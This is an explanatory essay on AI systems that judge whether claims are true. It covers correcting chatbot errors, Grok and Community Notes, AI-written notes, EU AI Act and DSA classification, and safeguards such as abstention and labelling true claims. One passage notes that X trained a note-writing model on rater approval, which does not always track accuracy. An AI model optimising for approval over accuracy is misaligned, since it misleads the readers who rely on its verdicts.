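No one can tell readers about a mistake without knowing who they were. According to Starbuck, Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google calls that figure unreliable, and it is weak evidence because it comes from the same technology that Starbuck says makes up facts. The dispute shows how little outsiders can learn about who saw a chatbot's mistake. Starbuck could describe only two encounters in 2025 with people who raised such statements with him.

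Corrections can also fail to reach copies of the error. Alimardani and Rigot describe a photograph of an injured man in a Gaza hospital that someone altered to give him a third leg, so that people could cite it as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. An investigator found the original, but the altered version kept circulating. A wrong verdict can also keep circulating after a correction once people have pasted it into Facebook posts, because nothing connects those posts to the system that produced the verdict.

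Even people who receive a correction may not fully accept it. Withdrawn information can keep shaping people's memories or judgements, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. People may also remember a claim after forgetting the warning that came with it, a related idea known as the sleeper effect.

In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) tested whether a careful retraction has a lasting effect. In May 2020 they showed readers of an Irish news site four true stories about COVID-19 and two invented ones. Right afterwards, they showed the invented stories again, said they had made them up, and gave accurate information on each topic. A week later, 1,547 people rated those two stories, along with two invented stories they hadn't seen.

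Participants first gave the invented stories an average truth rating of 29 on a scale from 0 to 100. After a week, they rated the retracted stories at 19 and the new ones at 22, so the retraction more than offset any extra belief from having seen the stories before. Greene and Murphy also found that the retracted stories had no lasting effect on people's plans, such as whether to get vaccinated. This is good evidence that a false belief can be corrected under favourable conditions.

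Participants were more likely to keep believing one story, which linked the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a firm known for misusing Facebook data. At the end of the second session, just after the researchers had explained that the story was false, 21.6% of participants still said they believed it, compared with 5% to 7% for the other three stories. About half of those who still believed the story about the app also reported a memory of it.

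Every group in the experiment received a retraction, so some of the fall in belief might have happened without one. The participants were also volunteers who had agreed to a second survey. But the retraction was close to ideal, since it was immediate and specific and came from the people who had invented the stories. Greene and Murphy note that general debriefings usually don't work as well as specific ones. A standing disclaimer that AI can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to be an adequate substitute for a specific correction.

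A verdict that rejected a true claim may be easier to undo than one that accepted a false claim. Correcting the verdicts on the Gaza photographs means confirming a claim that readers have dismissed, while correcting a false criminal record means debunking one that they now believe. The evidence for a difference comes from the experiment during the 2024 Olympics, in which confirmations had more lasting effects than debunkings. But that experiment did not test corrections that contradict an earlier verdict.

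### Labels and private answers

A label on a public post is one of the easiest verdicts to correct. Anyone who sees it can object, the platform can edit it in place, and everyone who opens the post afterwards will see the new version. The main obstacle is that most people see a post early. If, for example, the number of people arriving each hour halves every six hours, a correction made after six hours is in time for half of the eventual audience, and one made after a day is in time for only about 6%. The others will learn about it only if they return to the post or the platform notifies them.

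When a chatbot gives a wrong answer in a private conversation, the user is usually the only person who could notice, and they asked because they did not know. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a genuine letter about unpaid tax is a scam. Even if the company corrects the chatbot the next day, the old answer stays in the conversation, and the user has no reason to ask again before the letter's deadline passes.

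A company that keeps its users' conversations could search them for a known mistake and write to everyone who received it. But that would involve searching private messages, and the search might miss answers that worded the mistake differently. The company also could not reach people who had received the answer secondhand. For example, even if ChatGPT had corrected its answer a minute later, the screenshot posted under Newsom's photographs would still have shown the original answer, Kabul.

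## What happens to other ways of checking

Even if AI verdicts cause some harm, they may be better than what people would otherwise rely on. That depends on how well people check claims without AI, and on whether other ways of checking survive once AI is available.

### Searching the web instead

Media literacy guides often recommend searching online to check a doubtful claim. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments. In the first, 3,006 Americans judged popular news articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles at the same time, and their most common answer counted as correct. Encouraging people to search made them 19% more likely to judge a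 false or misleading article true, an increase of 5.7 percentage points.

In the next three experiments, people judged a false article, then searched and judged it again. Belief rose by about 7 points in each experiment. In one of them, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected the article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed it changed to "false". The effect was about as large three to six months after publication, when fact-checkers had had time to respond. Nobody in these three experiments judged an article twice without searching, so some of the change may come from answering twice. But the first experiment, which had a separate control group, also found that belief was higher among people who searched.

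In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results. The rise in belief was concentrated among people who got lower-quality results, which fits the idea of data voids. A false story often uses distinctive phrases, and searching for them leads to other sites that repeat it.

Ordinary search looks like a weak alternative for checking false news, but these findings don't show that it makes people worse at telling true from false. Searching raised belief in true articles about as much as in false ones, mainly for true articles from low-quality sources, so people's ability to tell them apart may have changed little. The experiments did not include chatbots, which often rely on web search themselves. In NPR's test of state-backed stories, chatbots did better than the first page of search results, but AI summaries did worse.

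Professional fact-checks are more reliable but scarce. Aslett and colleagues note that these checks often take days or weeks to appear, and that most false stories never get one. Community Notes is faster, but Bobek and colleagues found that the median helpful note appeared 21 hours after the post. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. So for most claims people ask Grok about, the realistic alternative is an ordinary search or no check at all.

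### Whether Grok replaces Community Notes

The comparison changes if AI reduces the amount of checking done in other ways. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated how much activity Community Notes would have had if Grok had never joined X. According to Indicator, they extended the trend from the three months before Grok's arrival in March 2025 and compared it with actual activity in the next three months. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the trend.

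This method attributes any change from the earlier trend to Grok. If contributors were writing 1,000 fewer notes each month before March and 2,000 fewer each month afterwards, the extra fall would count as Grok's effect, even if a quieter news season had caused it. The three months before Grok's arrival included the start of Donald Trump's second term, which may have made them unusually busy. Community Notes also had its own problems, including a fall in the share of notes that X displayed, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025 by Indicator's count.

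Renault and colleagues also saw fewer proposed notes. They suggested that chatbots may be a substitute for notes, but cautioned that their data do not show that Grok caused the drop.

Bobek and colleagues studied 69,157 posts on which users had called Grok, and tested whether posts with more calls were more or less likely to get a request for a Community Note or a helpful note. After adjusting for likes, replies, topic and other differences, they found no significant relationship with either. They concluded that Grok and Community Notes run largely in parallel, but acknowledged that they could not tell whether one influences the other.

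Their result is compatible with Zhou and Hou's. If some contributors stop writing notes altogether because Grok seems to make them unnecessary, notes will become rarer on all posts, and a comparison between posts will not detect the decline. Every post in the sample had at least one call to Grok, so the study did not compare them with posts that had none. And because the sample contained only some of Grok's replies, the count of calls per post was imprecise, which tends to hide real relationships.

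The two systems do attract attention to the same posts. Posts that users asked Grok to verify had 3.7 times the odds of getting a helpful note, compared with otherwise similar posts that drew other kinds of request. Grok replies could therefore replace some notes, and losing even a few could matter because a displayed note reaches far more people than a typical Grok reply. Suppose thirty replies on a post have 44 readers each, about 1,300 in all, and a displayed note would reach 100,000. If the replies lower the chance that the note appears by more than 1.3 percentage points, fewer people will see a check on average. Fewer notes would also let false posts spread further. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

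### Notes written by AI

AI can also add to the supply of notes by writing them. Indicator found that AI accounts wrote 11% of displayed notes in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. A later Indicator analysis found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026.

An AI writer must qualify before volunteers see its notes. As Miller and colleagues explain, software examines the writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a check for abuse, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find them helpful. Once admitted, the writer gets a daily quota that depends on its hit rate:

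hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

If raters find 15 of a writer's 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and reach no decision on the other 80, the writer's hit rate is 10% and it may submit 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% raises the limit to 500.

X does not let AI accounts rate notes, because its stated principle is that users, rather than the company or an AI system, decide which notes appear. This restriction also helps keep the raters' judgements independent of the writers'.

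Requiring human approval does not remove every risk. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. The note was wrong and was never approved, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. X also trained one of its note-writing models on notes that people had found helpful. This training rewards approval, which usually but not always goes with accuracy.

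### A field test of an AI note writer

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system declined to write a note about 36% of the time, usually because the post seemed unlikely to mislead anyone. The researchers compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

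X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, so comparing the raw percentages puts the AI writer at a disadvantage.

Li and Bakker therefore analysed the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. In a stricter comparison limited to people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes again scored higher for helpfulness, but the number that would have qualified for display did not differ significantly.

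The AI writer's most distinctive fault was writing unnecessary notes. When raters found at least some fault with a note, they called it unnecessary in 37% of ratings for AI notes and 26% for human notes. The AI sometimes mistook jokes or opinions for factual claims. Raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%).

This is good evidence that AI can write notes that people with different politics accept. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because raters can miss mistakes and the researchers did not check the notes against an independent standard. They also tested only their own system, and raters knew which notes came from AI.

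### Whether AI notes add to human ones

Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones, because the number of notes displayed each day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. The R Street Institute reached a similar conclusion about the first seven months. AI writers wrote 93 notes in September and 8,109 in February, while humans kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 a month.

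Later figures suggest that AI has also replaced some human notes. Let the number of displayed notes before AI writers arrived be 100, all of them by humans. A year later it was 186. By DiResta's count, X's own AI accounts wrote 55% of displayed notes that month, which leaves at most

186 × 0.45 ≈ 84

for humans. Displayed human notes had therefore fallen by at least 16%, though this is a rough estimate because the two sources may not cover exactly the same days. Readers still saw many more notes in total.

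The fall does not prove that AI discouraged people from writing, because Community Notes was already struggling and some contributors may have left for other reasons. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw no need to write an alternative. Without AI, some of those posts would have had no note, while others might have had a human one.

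AI notes could also discourage newcomers if fewer of the newcomers' own notes are displayed as a result. Indicator compared contributors whose first note scored just above the threshold for display with those whose first note scored just below it. Having a first note displayed made people 5% more likely to write another. If AI halved the share of newcomers who succeed, from 10% to 5%, the average newcomer would be only about 0.25% less likely to continue. This effect alone is too small to explain a large decline.

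Some contributors may move from writing notes to editing them. Under a feature that X announced in February 2026, an AI system drafts a note when a contributor requests one. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, people then rate the draft and suggest improvements, and the system decides whether a new version is better.

AI writers may also make better use of volunteers' time. The R Street Institute calculated that each displayed AI note required 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each displayed human note. Most notes never get enough ratings for a decision, so this saving could allow more notes of both kinds to appear.

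### Whether people lose the skill

AI could also weaken another check, people's own ability to judge claims. Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged pairs of headlines and images. The participants were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news in sessions with an AI chatbot, according to Conner-Simons in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. But when they later judged new items alone, they did worse than before.

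The study is small, and the later decline is harder to interpret than the immediate gain. People can tire of a task over four weeks, and later items can be harder. Attributing the decline to the chatbot would require a comparison with people who did the same task for four weeks without it.

If the chatbot did cause the decline, its overall effect depends on how often people use it. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy with the chatbot, *d* the loss without it, and *u* the share of claims on which someone uses it. The person becomes more accurate overall only if

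*u* > *d* / (*g* + *d*)

If consulting a chatbot improves people's judgements by 21% and, for illustration, their judgements without it get 10% worse, they would have to consult it about at least 32% of the claims they judge to avoid being worse off overall. Most people probably check far fewer than that. A chatbot could therefore improve nearly every judgement it helps with and still leave its users worse informed, because they make most of their judgements without it.

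### The case for automated fact-checkers

Thwaites and Watkins argue in *The Future of Fact-Checking* that careful use of automated fact-checkers would be a profound social good. They imagine a father who reads the false claim that seat belts are dangerous for children. He stops making his children wear them, which endangers the children he wants to protect. They argue that misinformation does a distinctive kind of harm by giving people bad reasons for acting, which makes it harder for them to pursue their own goals. It also helps powerful people exploit those who trust them. Human fact-checkers are too few and too slow to prevent much of this, and software could catch false claims before they spread.

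One objection draws on John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. If software flagged nearly every falsehood, people could reasonably believe whatever it left unflagged, but they would not know why their beliefs were true. Someone who believes a vaccine is safe only because no warning appeared may abandon that belief when a protester challenges it.

Thwaites and Watkins propose that developers limit the software to high-stakes claims, so that readers can't assume an unflagged claim is true, and that they show the evidence behind each flag. Experiments give reasons to doubt both proposals. Pennycook and colleagues found that many participants took a missing label as a sign of approval, even though the labels did not cover everything. Warren and colleagues found that people who got an explanation were less likely to open all the source documents than people who got none.

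Thwaites and Watkins also accept that developers' biases could affect which claims the software treats as high-stakes. They recommend publishing its training data and investing in research on bias, but acknowledge that bias may remain hard to detect.

### The case for many competing intermediaries

Richard Williams (2026) argues in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* against giving AI a central role in deciding what counts as misinformation. He notes that most people can't assess scientific evidence themselves, so they depend on intermediaries to pass expert knowledge on to them. These intermediaries keep one another reliable by disputing each other's claims.

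His next premise is that the developers of a central arbiter face a circular problem. They must know that its method is reliable to know that the claims it rejects are false, and vice versa. They can test only a small sample of its verdicts, so they need public debate to reveal the other mistakes. If the arbiter suppresses or displaces that debate, it damages the process that could have corrected it.

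He thinks relying on expert consensus does not solve the problem. Experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while disagreeing about the evidence, and a consensus can leave out dissenters or change over time. Some facts, such as that the Sun is a star, are settled for good, but political arguments are rarely about them.

The circle is less of a problem when independent evidence exists. When Grok said a photograph from Gaza was from Iraq, people could use the photographer's records to correct the error without first deciding whether Grok was reliable. But those records came from a news agency, so the example also supports Williams's view that an arbiter depends on other people's work. A disputed claim about a policy's effects may have no comparable record, which makes the circle harder to escape.

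The two positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Thwaites and Watkins do not want software to judge everything, and Williams would accept AI as one intermediary among many. They disagree mainly about whether good design can make a central checker safe. Thwaites and Watkins worry that people might stop thinking if the software became very accurate, and look for features that would prevent this. Williams doubts that anyone could know the software was accurate unless the public kept challenging it.

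Williams's alternative has drawbacks too. Disputes take time, and the father who reads about seat belts tonight may act before anyone has challenged the claim. The search experiments also show that access to many competing sources does not by itself protect people from false news. Williams partly anticipates this. He warns that it may be too much to expect citizens to learn to spot misinformation themselves, and he wants intermediaries to do more of the checking.

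Community Notes combines elements of both positions, because AI systems write many of the notes but people with opposing views must approve them. This provides the kind of challenge Williams values only if those people have knowledge that does not come from the AI. The AI writers depend on people, and the R Street Institute found that they often cite news agencies and professional fact-checkers. Some human writers now depend on AI too. For example, 2.6% of the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's sample linked to Grok.

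## How rules classify these systems, and which safeguards lower the stakes

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, and telling the public whether claims are true is not one of them. The list covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and elections, and names particular uses within each. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive and covers a system only if its provider intends it for one of those uses. Adding a human reviewer does not change the intended purpose. Providers may sell high-risk systems, but they must meet requirements on accuracy and on assessing and reducing risks.

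Judging truth can be listed as high-risk in one setting and not in another. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence for the police and systems that help judges research and interpret facts, but not a chatbot that tells the public whether a video of a police beating is real, even if millions of people see the answer.

### The entry on elections

The closest entry covers AI systems that are meant to influence an election or whether or how people vote, if people see the output directly. The European Commission's examples are software that targets political advertisements, chatbots that campaign for a candidate, and tools that match voters with parties. Coverage depends on what a system is meant to do, whether or not it changes any votes, so a system that influences votes by accident is not covered.

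General chatbots fall outside this entry if they have sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or providing only neutral facts about elections. EPD, a Brussels-based pro-democracy network, notes that a chatbot without them could apparently count as a voter advice tool. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), EPD criticises the draft guidelines for burying this rule and leaving its scope unclear. If someone asks whether a senator voted to cut pensions, the question is factual, but the answer may decide their vote. The draft's examples of neutral information, such as voting procedures and links to candidates' websites, do not settle such cases. EPD expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

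A chatbot that gives voters a wrong address may also fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists a neutral chatbot that gives voting times and places on behalf of election authorities as an example of what the entry does not cover. This fits the entry's aim of preventing undue interference in elections, but a wrong address can keep someone from voting even if nobody meant to interfere.

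None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies often replace the models behind their chatbots, so many exemptions will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

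### Rating a system by its type or by its reach

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks of their whole service and undergo independent audits. These risks include harm to elections, public debate, public health and media pluralism.

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under these rules, as Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, and its new duties start in January 2027. It is less clear whether those duties cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching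 the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system related to search.

The 2026 amendment also makes size a factor in the AI Act. It puts the Commission in charge of supervising AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines, and refers to their "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms". For these systems, which include Grok on X and AI Overviews in Google Search, the DSA's risk assessment comes first. The DSA also lets approved researchers request data from the companies. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

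The AI Act's list classifies a system by its purpose, while the DSA classifies a service by its reach. In the formula for expected harm, purpose mostly concerns *c*, the harm done when someone acts on a mistake, and reach concerns *n*, the number of people who see the mistake. Neither classification depends on how often the system is wrong or how many people believe it.

A developer knows a system's purpose before launch, so rating by type can prevent harm from the first day, even when the system is small. But this approach can miss a system with a harmless purpose and a very large audience. Rating by reach covers that system, but only once it has grown. A county chatbot that tells voters when the polls close could fall outside both, because its purpose is neutral and it has far fewer than 45 million users.

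### What one company's policy requires

AI companies also set rules for their customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists 11 high-risk areas, which include medicine, credit and employment but not news or journalism. When customers use the company's models to advise people or make decisions about them in these areas, a qualified person must review the recommendation before it is used, and the customer must disclose that AI helped produce it.

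Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) used to class "media or professional journalistic content" as high-risk if customers generated it automatically and published it. But it required human review only for advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected individuals. It is unclear whether a fact-check of a politician's speech would have required review.

The current policy also exempts general information, so it would not cover most verdicts. The answer to "Is it true that this drug is safe with alcohol?" is general information, but the answer to "Can I drink while taking my tablets?" is medical advice. A wrong answer to either question could do the same harm. Other companies may distinguish the two differently.

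### Making silence harder to misread

Labeling true claims as well as false ones is a safeguard against the implied truth effect, in which readers take a missing label as a sign of approval. Doing so removed the effect in the sharing experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. For Community Notes, this would require little new software. Wack and Warren examined X's public code and found that a single filter blocks the display of notes that vouch for a post. Such notes already make up 19.6% of the 3.1 million that volunteers have written since 2021.

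X said that raters often considered vouching notes unnecessary. But in the 2022 data, raters gave that reason in only 11.2% of their "Not Helpful" ratings of these notes, compared with 49.4% for notes that criticised a post. The case for excluding vouching notes therefore looks weaker than X suggested.

Volunteers had written vouching notes on only 1,557 of the 29,294 questioned posts (about 5%), so even if X displayed them all, most true posts would remain unconfirmed. A "true" label can also lend credibility to a post that is accurate but misleading in context, and make people doubt true posts that have no label. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, and Wack and Warren recommend that platforms test displaying vouching notes publicly.

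A platform could also state its coverage, for example by telling readers that it labels about 3% of false posts. In the Bayesian model, a reader who knows this gains almost no confidence in a post from a missing label. The statement is easy to display, but the figure is hard to obtain because the platform must estimate how many false posts it has missed. If 5% of posts are false and fact-checkers review a random sample of 2,000, they will find about 100 false posts. If three of those have labels, the estimate is 3%, but the true coverage could easily be anywhere from 1% to 8%.

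It is unclear whether readers would take such a statement into account. Pennycook and colleagues gave all participants in their second experiment the same coverage figure, so they could not measure the effect of a lower one.

Before launching labels, platforms could learn more about their effects by showing them to a random group of users and comparing how that group and a control group rate the same unlabelled posts. Small effects require large samples. In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, a sample of 5,271 people gave an estimated rise of 1.1 points, with a margin of about 0.65 either way. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it would take about 21,000 people. A large platform could reach that many far more easily than a university could.

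Such a test delays the launch and leaves the control group without warnings that might have helped. It may also understate the label's effect, because if people who see a label share a false post less, fewer people in the control group will encounter it. Even so, a test on the platform's own users would be more informative than the existing experiments, whose estimates of the size of the implied truth effect differ.

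### Giving fewer wrong verdicts

Declining to give verdicts on breaking news prevents errors caused by thin evidence. Grok did this when it repeatedly replied that it could not verify the rumour about an Iranian general. But after the strike on the school in Minab, Grok relayed a sound fact-check hundreds of times, and a strict rule against such verdicts would have blocked those answers.

Suppose that in the first hours after an event an arbiter is right 70% of the time. If each right verdict does one unit of good and each wrong one does *w* units of harm, abstaining is better when

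0.3*w* > 0.7

or when *w* is greater than about 2.3. On these invented numbers, the arbiter should answer a question about a celebrity's outfit but abstain when someone asks whether an evacuation order is real. It should also link to the emergency services, since a bare refusal leaves the person with nothing. A better rule would depend on the evidence instead of the time, and allow a verdict as soon as a reliable source has examined the claim.

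The wording of an abstention also needs testing, because the verdict "unverifiable" had inconsistent effects on trust in the studies by He and colleagues.

An arbiter can also describe a disagreement without settling it. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) summarises a proposal by Asmolov for AI systems that set out competing interpretations and the assumptions behind them. This approach suits disputes about whether a policy worked, but not invented stories.

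Curated evidence addresses a different cause of error, web searches that find poor sources or none. Giving models summaries of existing fact-checks greatly improved their scores in the PolitiFact test. Stanford warns that a database of curated evidence would have to cover many topics, stay up to date and deal with conflicting evidence. It would also depend on fact-checkers, many of whom have lost funding. Stremlau and colleagues report that Meta has scaled back its partnerships with them in favour of community notes. If many arbiters use the same database, they will all repeat its mistakes.

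Requiring agreement from independent raters can stop a mistaken verdict before the public sees it. Wack and Warren's data suggest that Community Notes does this to some extent. Among posts that volunteers had criticised in a note, a note was displayed on 27.5% of those Grok had judged false and 15.5% of those it had judged true. Raters were therefore less willing to approve criticism of posts that were probably accurate, though this evidence relies on Grok's own verdicts.

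The main drawbacks are delay and low coverage. According to a summary by Stremlau and colleagues, 29 fact-checkers interviewed by Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts complained that community notes appear slowly and that AI tools are biased and miss context. The three researchers recommend combining AI, community notes and professional fact-checkers. AI could then handle routine claims while people focus on difficult or dangerous ones.

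Stremlau and colleagues describe a model by Africa Check founder Cunliffe-Jones that helps fact-checkers prioritize claims that could cause substantive harm. An AI arbiter could use a similar model to decide when to abstain or ask for human review. This would rate each claim separately, which neither the AI Act nor the DSA does. But the arbiter could mistake a dangerous claim for a harmless one and skip the review it needed.

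### Helping readers catch and undo mistakes

Showing sources lets readers check a verdict, though the experiment by Warren and colleagues did not establish how much this helps. Links are easy to add if the system already searches the web, but few people on social media open them. The system could instead quote the decisive sentence next to its verdict. This would save readers a click, but the quote might mislead them if the rest of the document supported a different verdict.

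Conservative readers might also trust a model's sources less, even when its verdict is right. In the PolitiFact test, Stanford found that nearly 99% of the sources cited by models with web search were generally credible, but that overall they leaned left. The lean remained when the researchers left out PolitiFact itself. Nobody yet knows whether it comes from the models, their search tools or the mix of news available online.

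If an arbiter reverses a verdict, it can notify the people who saw the original. Greene and Murphy's experiment suggests that specific retractions can work, but a phone notification days later may work less well than their immediate debriefing.

The company must also keep a record of who saw what, which reduces users' privacy. Many notices will go to people who don't need them. If a wrong label reaches a million people and one in eight believes it, notifying everyone would interrupt 875,000 people who never believed it. Some of them may then trust the arbiter's correct verdicts less.

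Professional fact-checkers have no standard practice for corrections that AI systems could copy. Stremlau and colleagues describe research by Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John on how members of a European fact-checking network publish corrections. The research found that these practices depend more on each organisation's culture than on shared norms, and that standard-setting bodies do not systematically supervise them.

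### Three deployments compared

How much these safeguards help depends on where a company uses the arbiter. The example below compares three deployments: a chatbot privately answers a film trivia question, a chatbot publicly answers a question about a polling place on election day, and a platform automatically labels every post that makes a certain claim "false". The numbers are invented, except for 12.5%, which is roughly the share of readers misled by a wrong "false" verdict in the ChatGPT experiment.

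| | Film trivia | Polling place | Platform-wide label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Reach | 1 person | 2,000 voters | 10 million people |
| Reliance: share of readers who believe a wrong verdict | 90% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Shared error | Makes no difference | Falls on one district | Everyone sees the same mistake |
| Reversibility: share of misled readers corrected in time | 0% | 20% | 60% |
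| **People left misled if the verdict is wrong** | **0.9** | **400** | **500,000** |
| **Expected number left misled per verdict** | **0.09** | **4** | **10,000** |

The film answer has the highest error rate and the most trusting reader, and nobody corrects it. It is still the least harmful, because the worst likely result is a wrong answer in a trivia quiz. A standing disclaimer is probably enough of a safeguard.

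The chatbot's polling answer is right 99% of the time, but a mistake would cause 400 people to lose their votes. If the district favours one candidate by 70% to 30%, that candidate loses a net 160 votes, which would decide a close race. The best safeguard is for the chatbot to decline to answer and link to the election office. Users would lose very little, because an authoritative answer already exists. Under the AI Act's draft guidelines, the chatbot would probably not be high-risk, and the DSA's strictest duties would apply only if it were part of a very large service.

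The harm from the label depends on the claim. If the claim is celebrity gossip, half a million people may be wrong about something that hardly matters. If it is a true warning about a recalled medicine, and one in a thousand of the misled readers takes that medicine, 500 people may keep taking it. The label can also change what readers believe about posts without one, an effect the table does not include. At this scale, independent raters, tests before launch and notices of reversal are probably justified. The AI Act's list does not cover such a label, but the DSA would require a very large platform to consider its risks.

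The same question can have very different stakes in another deployment. Suppose a voter privately asks the chatbot about their polling place three weeks before the election. The error rate is still 1% and reliance is still 25%, but the verdict reaches one person, and official letters correct 90% of misled voters in time. The expected loss is

0.01 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.00025 votes

This is one 16,000th of the loss from the public answer on election day. Making the election-day chatbot ten times as accurate would only reduce its expected loss to a tenth.

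Film trivia can also become high-stakes. If a prediction market uses the arbiter to decide which film won an award, and $3 million depends on the answer, a 10% error rate means $300,000 goes to the wrong people on average.
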